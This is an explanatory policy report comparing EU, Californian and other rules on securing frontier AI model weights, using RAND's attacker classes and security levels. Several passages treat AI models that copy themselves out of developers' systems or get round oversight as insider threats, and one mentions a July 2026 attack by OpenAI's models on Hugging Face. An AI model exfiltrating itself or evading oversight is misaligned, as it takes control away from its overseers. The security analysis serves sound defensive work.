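# Security requirements for frontier AI models: the EU rules compared with United States rules and developers' own pledges

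## What model weights are, who might steal them, and the kinds of rules that protect them

Security requirements for frontier AI models are rules that require or encourage the companies building the most capable AI systems to protect them from theft. The European Union's AI Act, which covers both AI systems and the models they are built on, imposes a binding security duty and is accompanied by a Code of Practice. California has passed a law on what developers must disclose, and New York and Illinois have followed. United States agencies publish guidance and write security terms into contracts. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published their own policies. These companies are called providers in European texts and developers in American ones. Most of the rules focus on protecting the model's weights.

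### What a thief gains

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights (the EU's Code calls them parameters), and a fixed scheme for combining them, called the architecture. Training on massive amounts of data gradually adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and the final weights hold what it has learned. A computer can then answer questions by loading the weights and running each question through the architecture, without the developer's involvement.

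Someone who copies a model's weights avoids almost all the cost of making the model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Besides the weights, the thief needs only the model's architecture and computers to run it on. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief may be able to work it out from their structure.

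Most of a developer's safeguards are outside the model itself. When a customer uses a model over the internet, the developer's servers can screen the question and the answer, keep a log, and close the account of someone who appears to be planning an attack. A stolen copy runs on the thief's machines, without these safeguards. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, so a stolen copy keeps the refusals, but the thief can remove them with further training. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, points out that companies commonly keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the built-in refusals, for internal testing and research. A thief who stole one of these would not need to retrain it to remove refusals.

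A developer cannot take back stolen weights. The thief can make more copies at almost no cost, and a patch or a ban takes effect only on the developer's own servers. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press accounts of a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. The report excludes models whose weights a developer publishes on purpose, because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

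Besides weights, developers can lose the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train, which are the subject of a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone can reveal a technique in a conversation. Weights are easier to guard because they fill terabytes of storage, so a copy is slow to move and easier to notice, and because most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file.

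### Attackers and security levels

Of the possible thieves that writers on the subject discuss, states have the strongest motive. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that China's main target is the unreleased models inside American companies, which could speed up Chinese AI research. It adds that Chinese developers could use the outputs of a stolen model to train smaller, cheaper ones (a method called distillation) and so get round American limits on chip exports. The piece gives less evidence of actual thefts from AI developers. It cites a 2023 break-in to OpenAI's internal messaging system, which exposed design details, and the 2024 charges against a former Google employee over AI trade secrets, but neither was a theft of weights.

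Some threats start inside the company. An employee may sell access or hold a grudge, and a model may try to copy itself out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats such models as a distinct form of insider threat, and the EU's Code also counts AI models among the insiders to guard against.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), sorts attackers by their means, regardless of motive. It defines five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) and five matching security levels (SL). Companies and policymakers have since adopted this scale as a common vocabulary.

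| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting advantages | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, access to sensitive systems | SL3 |
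| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, including hackers, spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, access to intercepted communications | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5 |

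Each class has all the capacities of the ones below it. The step from OC3 to OC4 matters most for the rules because it is the step from criminals to states. OC4 operations are routine for a state, and the top nations can run more than 100 of them a year. An SL3 system can likely stop criminal groups and insiders, but the definition does not require it to stop an ordinary operation by a foreign intelligence service. SL5 is defined more cautiously than the other levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations.

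To decide which defences belong at which level, Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways of getting at weights and drew on interviews with 32 experts, eight of them senior security staff at frontier AI companies. The experts scored, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. Bribing an employee scored 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3. Planting a spy as a job candidate scored 1 for the lowest three classes, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Nevo and colleagues then placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1, so protection against bribery starts at SL3 and against planted recruits at SL4. They adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts.

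The levels are cumulative, and the jump from SL3 to SL4 shows up in particular controls.

- At SL3 authorised staff reach the weights only through software designed to make copying harder. SL4 adds limits, enforced in hardware, on how fast data can leave the place where the weights sit. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to get out.
- SL3 relies on encrypting the weights in storage and while they travel between machines. SL4 adds confidential computing, which also shields them while the model is running, so that an intruder who controls the rest of the server cannot simply read them from memory.
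- SL3 calls for two independent layers of security and SL4 for four. A state may hold many "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, and the defender has to expect several layers to fail. SL5 calls for eight.

Experts agreed closely on the lists for SL1 and SL2 and much less on the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about limiting the speed of outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and cheap and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Nevo and colleagues write that the levels "are not meant to be used as a standard", and they do not say which model needs which level, but several developers now use the levels in their pledges. This makes any claim to have reached SL3 ambiguous. It can mean that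 the system would stop OC3 attackers, or that the company has put in place the controls on RAND's list, which is far easier to show.

### How far off SL4 and SL5 are

When the report came out, frontier companies had not fully adopted even its basic recommendations, such as keeping all copies of the weights in a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access. According to the report, most of these were feasible within about a year. SL5 was out of reach, it said, because no one at the time could protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers, and building the missing defences might take about five years.

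The most detailed plan since then comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. It wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The first draft of its standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, concentrates on the measures that take years to prepare. The draft puts all work on the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, sealed enclaves hold the weights and run only code that has passed testing and carries a valid signature, and a physical limit caps the data that can leave each enclave. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model across several sites.

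The plan has not been implemented, and developers do not fully control two parts of it. AI chips do not yet offer all the protection the design needs, and their makers exclude physical attacks from their security claims. The task force is unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The draft contains no measures aimed specifically at models that try to escape, although Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states to cover much of that threat.

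Others have also concluded that developers may need government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that protecting techniques at levels 4 and 5 would reshape how a company works and might need support from the national security community. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level. In May 2026, after Anthropic had judged the hacking skills of its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos*, a memo from the research group IAPS, called for federal action to protect frontier models. Its recommendations include faster work on technical standards for high-security data centres, according to PYMNTS's *IAPS Recommends Federal Action to Secure Frontier AI Models From Theft*.

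Estimates of developers' security levels are few and informal. Thiergart (2025), in the May talk *Security*, judged that most laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving on to SL3, with perhaps a few beginning SL4. About a year later, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimated that frontier companies as a group were broadly at SL3. Citing Anthropic's own Risk Report of February 2026, the essay says the company has taken some steps towards SL4: it allows only approved programs to run on certain systems, and its network limits outgoing data, though not yet in hardware as SL4 requires. The essay reports signs of similar steps at OpenAI, but less public detail.

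Neither estimate rests on a published inspection. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and so works with the companies' security staff, while the essay relies largely on what companies have chosen to disclose. A single number for a whole company also hides weak spots, and RAND stresses that one unguarded route can be enough. In April 2026, a contractor's access reportedly let an unauthorised group reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. The group used the model and is not known to have copied it, but RAND lists reviews of suppliers' security as a control as early as SL2.

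Attackers may also be getting more capable. RAND measured its classes of attacker in people, months and dollars, but AI models can now do some of the work that used to need specialists. According to figures in the essay, the time between finding a software flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. Nevo, too, expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources. If that is right, a group with an OC2 budget may be able to do what took an OC3 group in 2024, and a company that met SL3 against the attackers of 2024 would have to do more to meet it now.

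### Five kinds of rule

Statutes, contracts and company blog posts may use almost the same words about keeping out criminal hackers, but they differ in who can hold the company to them. The rules on weight security fall into five kinds.

- A legal duty of result obliges a company to achieve an outcome, such as adequate protection of its model, and leaves the choice of controls to the company.
- A voluntary code that evidences compliance lists measures that a company may adopt and then cite to show that it meets a legal duty; in the EU, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, the code is optional but the duty is not.
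- A disclosure law obliges a company to make public how it handles security, without itself fixing how strong that security must be.
- Government guidance recommends controls, and it binds a company only where a contract or another law makes it a condition.
- A company pledge is a policy that a developer writes for itself and can later rewrite, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published one.

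## The EU duty and the security commitments in the Code of Practice

The EU's rules on weight security start from Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. "Systemic risk" means the harm that the most capable models could do across the EU market, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations carries it. In July 2025 CSET gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of such models. Providers must notify the Commission of these models. The security duty applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese ones.

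The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission gained the power to enforce it, including with fines, on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025, including all four of CSET's examples, have a later deadline, and their providers must comply by 2 August 2027.

The Act does not define "adequate". The closest it comes to an explanation is Recital 115, one of the numbered notes at the front of the law that help courts interpret it but impose no duties themselves. According to the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, providers should consider accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, attempts to get round safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. They could protect against these by securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. The recital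 calls for protection over the model's whole life only "if appropriate", and it does not specify which attackers providers must defend against or how strong the protection must be. A regulator investigating a theft with only this text as guidance would have to decide afterwards what protection the provider should have had.

The Code of Practice gives more detail on the duty for companies that want it. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments, the sixth of which covers security. A provider that signs can use its adherence to show that it meets Article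 55, which CSET calls a "presumption of conformity". Regulators can still rebut this presumption, because the chapter's list of objectives states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### The Security Goal

Commitment 6 repeats the Act's phrase about adequate protection but omits the recital's "if appropriate". It adds that the protection must keep the systemic risks that could arise from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release at an acceptable level. The signatory decides what is acceptable. For each risk, such as help with biological weapons, it defines measurable tiers of model capability, and its safety framework outlines the security measures each tier requires. It may develop, release or use a model only while the risks are acceptable, so a company whose security is too weak for its model is supposed to hold the model back until the security is adequate,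 which can mean halting development.

Under Measure 6.1, each signatory sets out a Security Goal specifying the attackers its security is meant to stop. The goal must include non-state external threats, insider threats and "other expected threat actors", and take account of the current and expected capabilities of the signatory's models.

Samwald and colleagues quantify only the first of these groups, non-state external threats. They define such a threat as an operation roughly comparable to ten experienced security professionals working for several months and spending up to EUR 1 million. The professionals already own major attack infrastructure but start with no access to the target.

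The Code's minimum outside attacker is almost exactly the one in RAND's class OC3, which an SL3 system is supposed to stop. The Code uses a different currency and puts insiders, whom RAND includes in OC3, in a separate group. It does not use RAND's class numbers or security levels, and it mentions RAND's report only once, as an example of guidance that a provider may compare itself with.

The insider group includes senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models with access to sensitive resources, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. It also covers accidental leaks. The group has no specified budget or head count.

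The list does not name states. The word "non-state" excludes intelligence services from the first group, and the chapter does not describe how strong a state attacker would be. The insider group covers a state that plants a spy on the staff. Otherwise, a state counts only if the provider decides it is an "expected" threat actor.

There is a fair case that that phrase covers states. The glossary treats any list that follows the word "including" as a minimum, and under the recitals the chapter should be interpreted so that it stays effective as AI develops. Given The Cipher Brief's argument about China, the developer of a leading model would struggle to claim that it expects no attack by a state. Against this reading, the drafters were clearly working from RAND's scale, and they reproduced its third class but left out its fourth, the first to include states. Few companies, if any, had reached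 SL4 when the Code came out, so a rule requiring it would have put most signatories in breach on the day they signed.

The Code probably allows a Security Goal that covers only criminal groups and insiders, at least for a model well behind the most capable ones. A frontier provider that set the same goal would be relying on a gap in the wording, and the AI Office could reasonably ask why it expects no state to attack.

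As AI models take over some of a hacker's work, more groups may fit this definition, as well as RAND's OC3. The glossary requires only that an operation be "roughly comparable" to the work of ten professionals, so two people with capable AI agents might qualify.

### When protection starts and when it ends

The commitment covers a model's whole life, including its development, which matters because a company's unreleased models are often its most capable. The glossary counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model, so the commitment also covers a "helpful-only" copy kept for research.

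Measure 6.2 lets a signatory phase in its controls "appropriately" as the model becomes more capable, so not every control has to be in place on the first day of training. A model a few days into training can do little, and its weights may have lighter protection than the finished version will need.

A signatory must maintain the controls until it publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them, so archived weights still need protection after the model leaves the market. Publishing the weights ends Commitment 6 for that model, but the provider must first find the risks of publication acceptable under the rest of the chapter.

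The commitment can end earlier under an exemption for any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief gains little by stealing such a model. As downloadable models improve, a model that once led the field can become exempt without any decision by its provider or the AI Office.

Commitment 6 does not explain how to decide whether a model is "inferior" to a downloadable one. A model might be weaker than a downloadable rival at most tasks but stronger at finding software flaws, and the text leaves open whether that model is "inferior". The Code gives a more precise test for another exemption, which covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The model's scores on relevant benchmarks must all be equal to or lower than the earlier model's, apart from minor differences that add no material risk, and the provider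 must leave a margin for uncertainty. Commitment 6 has no such test, but the glossary does specify that its comparison is between single versions of models, so a company cannot exempt a powerful research version because its weaker public version qualifies.

The exemption also does not specify how the rival's weights must have become public. Read literally, it would apply even if thieves posted one company's model online, and every other signatory could then stop guarding any model weaker than the stolen one. An exempt model remains subject to the Act's own duty of adequate protection, but that duty presumably requires very little for a model nobody needs to steal.

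### The controls in Appendix 4

A signatory uses Appendix 4 of the chapter to meet its Security Goal. The appendix lists 25 objectives in five groups, and each objective has one or more named controls.

| Part of Appendix 4 | Objectives | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 General security | 4 | Multi-factor login, checks on every device that joins the network, email filtering, rules on removable drives, regular software updates |
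| 4.2 Unreleased weights | 6 | Registry of all copies, alerts on copying, encryption, confidential computing, restricted entry to data centres |
| 4.3 Access through software | 4 | Explicit authorisation of people and programs, security review of the software, limits on output, few people with direct access |
| 4.4 Insider threats | 4 | Background checks, staff training, sandboxes around models, checks on training data |
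| 4.5 Assurance | 7 | Outside reviews, simulated attacks, rewards for finding bugs, integrity tests of staff, intrusion detection, a response team |

The second group protects the weights in storage, in transit and in use. The company keeps a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores them. Copying the weights to a device that the company does not manage triggers an alert. The weights stay encrypted in storage and in transit, with at least 256-bit security, and the keys are kept in a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that makes them hard to extract. Machines decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not keep data when the power goes off. Confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs. The company admits only staff who need to be in the data centre and regularly inspects it for unauthorised people and devices.

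Some people and programs still need access to the weights to run the model, and the third group of commitments limits that access. The company authorises each person and program individually and checks the list at least every six months. A security team or an automated tool reviews any software that uses the weights. That software makes bulk copying harder, for instance by limiting how much data it can send out, and few people may bypass it.

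Insider controls begin before hiring, with background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access. The company also runs models inside sandboxes, such as virtual machines that cut the model's code off from the rest of the network, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company's systems. Samwald and colleagues also ask companies to check training data for signs of tampering, which is a risk of sabotage rather than theft.

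The same chapter also increases the number of people with sensitive access. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released model and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators may use these models over the internet, on the company's premises or on hardware that it supplies, and the company may set different security measures for each version. Evaluators who test a model before release need their own security procedures, and the duty to give them access does not override the background checks.

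Some of these controls go further than the Code's minimum attacker would suggest. Confidential computing is an SL4 control on RAND's list, and the limits on output resemble another SL4 control, though the Code does not require hardware to enforce them. A signatory that implemented all of Appendix 4 would therefore have some, but far from all, of the defences RAND lists against states.

Appendix 4 also has gaps. It does not list a review of suppliers' security, which RAND includes at SL2. The recital mentions algorithms alongside weights, but no objective in the appendix covers the training techniques that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied. The general network controls protect those techniques to some extent, but most of the appendix is about weights.

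### Firm wording and soft wording

Measure 6.2 lets a signatory replace any named control, for example because its computer systems are unusual, as long as the alternative achieves the same objective. One objective is to prevent unauthorised access to the weights during use. A company whose chips cannot run confidential computing at the scale it needs might instead run the model on servers with no remote administration, in a locked room under constant watch. It would then have to justify the substitute in its report to the AI Office.

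Under the Code's security objectives, signatories commit to preventing unauthorised copying to unmanaged devices and unauthorised access to stored weights. They commit only to reducing the risk of theft through software interfaces and of a model copying itself out. This weaker commitment reflects what current security can achieve, but it makes failure harder to prove.

Five of the 25 entries include the words "as appropriate": encryption, confidential computing, outside security reviews, simulated attacks and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws). The encryption entry uses both "always" and "as appropriate" in the same sentence about encrypting weights. The registry of copies, the six-monthly access check, the background checks, the sandboxes and the intrusion-detection tools on all networks and devices have no such qualifier.

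The glossary limits signatories' choice by defining "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether by best practice or by something more advanced. "Best practice" means what providers of such models accept as working best at the time. So if the leading companies adopt confidential computing, it becomes difficult for any of them to call it inappropriate, but the wording puts little pressure on anyone to go first. It is also unclear whether a company that judges a control inappropriate has "departed" from it and owes the AI Office a justification, or has simply applied the entry as written.

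The wording is weakest where outsiders might check a company's claims. Three of the five qualified entries are in the assurance group. The entry on outside reviews has a second condition, because its objective is external validation "if internal expertise is inadequate". The company judges its own expertise, so a large developer with a strong security team could conclude that it never needs an outside reviewer, and nothing in Appendix 4 clearly contradicts that conclusion. Most of the intervals are also vague. Reviews are "regular", simulated attacks "frequent" and integrity tests of staff "periodic". Only the access check has a numerical interval, which is six months.

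### What the AI Office gets to see

A signatory sends two documents to the AI Office. The first is its safety framework, which covers its general approach and goes in without redactions within five business days of the company's final approval. The second is a Model Report, due by the time the model reaches the market. On security, the Model Report has to contain:

- the Security Goal and every security control in place
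- an account of how the controls meet the goal, including how far they match international standards or guidance such as RAND's report
- a justification for each substitute control
- any available reports from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows
- new or materially changed security measures planned for later versions.

The full Model Report gives the AI Office far more than a regulator could learn from a company's published policy, but it arrives late if the aim is to prevent theft. Before launch, when the unreleased weights may be at their most valuable, the AI Office may have only the framework with its high-level description. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it can accept the full Model Report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the company provides an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any material changes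 in the wider risk landscape, but the full description of security controls can come later.

A signatory may redact the Model Report where national security laws that bind it require this. For American developers, these redactions could one day cover details of their defences against foreign intelligence services, which would show whether a state-level Security Goal was credible. The smallest companies may also give less detail.

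Providers update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, with exceptions such as when a model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed. A serious incident or a near miss can also require an update. Signatories publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove anything that would weaken security or expose commercial secrets. CSET criticised these limits for reducing outside scrutiny. Keeping the details of defences secret is sensible, but publishing the Security Goal would help thieves very little because it names only a class of attacker.

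### Reporting a theft

If a signatory's model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of the involvement. The deadline explicitly covers theft of the weights and a model copying itself out. Samwald and colleagues define such "exfiltration" to include unauthorised access to weights in secure storage, so a company that finds an intruder in the system should not wait for proof that a copy left. A reasonable suspicion that the model helped cause the breach is enough to require a report.

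The initial report is due within two days if a model's involvement leads to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within ten days if it leads to a death. The report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The analysis of root causes can come later. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

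It is less clear whether companies outside the Code must report the theft of a model's weights. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its definition, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers a malfunction or other incident of an AI *system* that leads to death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not mention theft of weights, so a provider might argue that a copied file has not yet harmed anyone, while a regulator might answer that the loss of a model worth hundreds of millions is serious harm to property. DLA Piper notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined.

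Without the five-day rule, a plain theft of weights may therefore not be clearly reportable, and the rule applies only to signatories. It is also unclear whether the Act covers other kinds of incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Act covered the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but may not cover future incidents. OpenAI reported that attack to the AI Office.

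### Fines

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one once turnover passes EUR 500 million, so a company with EUR 20 billion in turnover could be fined up to EUR 600 million.

To fine a provider, the Commission must find that it infringed the Act intentionally or negligently. A theft alone does not prove this, since a company that lost its weights to a state despite strong, well-documented defences could argue that its protection was adequate. Careless security could lead to a fine even if nothing is stolen. The same maximum fine applies to a company that withholds documents, supplies misleading information, refuses access to a model for evaluation or fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has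 requested. These infringements are easier to prove than inadequate security and may become the more common ground for a fine. Before any decision, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the provider and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Breaking the Code is not in itself an infringement, because the fine is for breaching the Act. However, the Commission must take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. Article 101 does not specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But if a company wrote down a Security Goal and then neglected it, that goal could also become the best evidence of its negligence.

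### Who signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the smaller signatories may have no model in the systemic-risk category, and the Commission describes that chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers.

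Some companies signed with complaints. Google warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, and xAI called some requirements outside the safety chapter "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Bertuzzi reports that the United States government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

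Meta refused to sign the Code and was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. Neither were the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Security controls are unlikely to be the main obstacle for DeepSeek or Alibaba, because they publish the weights of many of their models and Commitment 6 stops applying to a model once its weights are published. The commitment would still apply to those models before release and to any that the companies keep private.

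A company that does not sign the Code has to satisfy Article 55 by other means and tell the AI Office how it does so. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's own measures with those in the Code. Such companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. Appendix 4 therefore still matters to companies that refuse to sign. Meta, for example, would probably explain its own security by reference to the appendix, without the benefit of the doubt that signatories get. CSET anticipated this when it called the Code a signal of the depth and rigour that regulators might look for from companies taking another route.

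The Commission has given signatories some leeway in return. It acknowledged that they might need time to carry out the Code in full, and gave the cybersecurity measures under Commitment 6 as its example. The AI Office would not necessarily treat a company that was still catching up as having broken its commitments. The FAQ gives no end date for this leeway, but bases it on the Code having come out "only recently", in July 2025. That reason was weaker by August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. Wright (2026) reported in *AI Round-Up* that the AI Office formally asked leading developers for details of their security practices that month. A signatory can also withdraw at any time, but it would then have to show compliance in the same way as a company that never signed.

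### Missing guidance on Commitment 6

Official guidance could settle the open questions about expected attackers, inferior models and appropriate controls. Such guidance exists for Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in late October, analyses the wording, context and purpose of each measure in that commitment, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and makes recommendations, including a detailed checklist for the main measure. No equivalent for Commitment 6 appears to be public.

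The AI Office also discusses the Code with its signatories in a taskforce that it chairs. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, has published accounts of two of the taskforce's 2026 meetings, and neither mentions weight security. *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* covers the third meeting. *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* covers the fourth, held on 17 July, which dealt with monitoring models after release, clauses that let a company take more risk if a competitor does, and copyright. Members may have raised security without a public record, since companies have good reason not to discuss their defences in front of competitors.

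For now, each signatory interprets Commitment 6 for itself and learns whether the AI Office agrees when it submits a Model Report or answers a request for information. The Commission has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. The Commission can issue clarifying guidance before then, but a change to the text, such as adding states to the list of attackers, would bind only companies that signed the new version.

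## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws that followed

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they protect their model weights and to follow what they publish. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it does not require their security to be adequate. The Assembly passed it by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

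An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to put cybersecurity protections in place before they began training a covered model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It also called for annual independent audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, and penalties of up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. SB 53 doesn't require audits or security protections before training, and it allows 15 days for most reports. New York and Illinois have since adopted the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois has also adopted the audits.

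### Which companies SB 53 covers

SB 53 uses two thresholds, training compute and revenue. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's figure, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the AI Act's presumption but outside SB 53. SB 53's count includes later fine-tuning and other retraining, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train an existing model.

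A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to, so a company can qualify well before it launches anything. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory owned by a large technology company therefore counts as large.

SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to describe their security. Frontier developers with less revenue must publish a short report on each model they deploy, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law's civil penalties do not apply to them. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue could therefore hold weights as dangerous as anyone's without telling the public how it protects them.

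The state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year and send recommendations to the Legislature, starting by 1 January 2027. It can recommend a different threshold but cannot adopt one.

### What the security clause requires

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it approaches ten subjects. The seventh is the cybersecurity practices it uses to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law contains no other rule on how developers protect weights.

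The clause covers both insiders and outsiders, and it includes tampering, for example by an employee who secretly alters a model so that it behaves badly in certain situations. But it doesn't specify a class of attacker, a budget, a security level or any controls. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for developers' disclosures and required developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

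Two companies with very different security could therefore both comply. One might publish a paragraph about encrypting its weights and restricting access to them, while another might commit to hardware limits on outgoing data, one of the controls RAND lists for stopping attacks by states. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the first company would at least have to state which attackers it means to stop and show the AI Office how its controls would stop them.

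The clause refers to modifying or transferring a model's weights, so its wording does not cover someone who gains unauthorised access to a model and uses it without copying or changing the weights, as a group reportedly did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The clause also does not mention the training techniques that rivals might steal.

SB 53 does not define "internal party", so it is unclear whether the term includes a model that copies itself out of the developer's systems. The EU's Code counts AI models as insiders. In California, a developer would more naturally address this risk under the tenth subject in its framework, which covers the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

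### What still binds a developer

SB 53 turns a company's own promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish its framework and also "implement" and "comply with" it, and failing to comply is itself a violation. If the framework commits the company to checking every six months who can access the weights, and the company stops, the state can seek a penalty even if nobody has stolen anything. Before SB 53, a developer could quietly drop such a promise and answer mainly to its critics.

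The weakness of this approach is that the company decides how much to promise. A framework that promises "appropriate safeguards" gives the Attorney General very little to enforce, while a company that makes precise commitments can be in breach for missing a deadline, so a cautious lawyer would advise the vaguer text. Customers, investors and European regulators may want more detail, but SB 53 itself adds little pressure to provide it.

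A company can also change its framework. It must review it at least once a year and, after a material modification, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer that finds a security commitment too expensive can therefore lawfully weaken it, if it does so openly and before breaking it.

A separate rule bars any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about how they follow their frameworks. A statement is not a violation if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that claims to have reached RAND's SL3 security level because it has installed the listed controls could probably defend the claim as reasonable, even if a criminal group could still get in. Its defence would be much weaker if it had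 installed only half of them.

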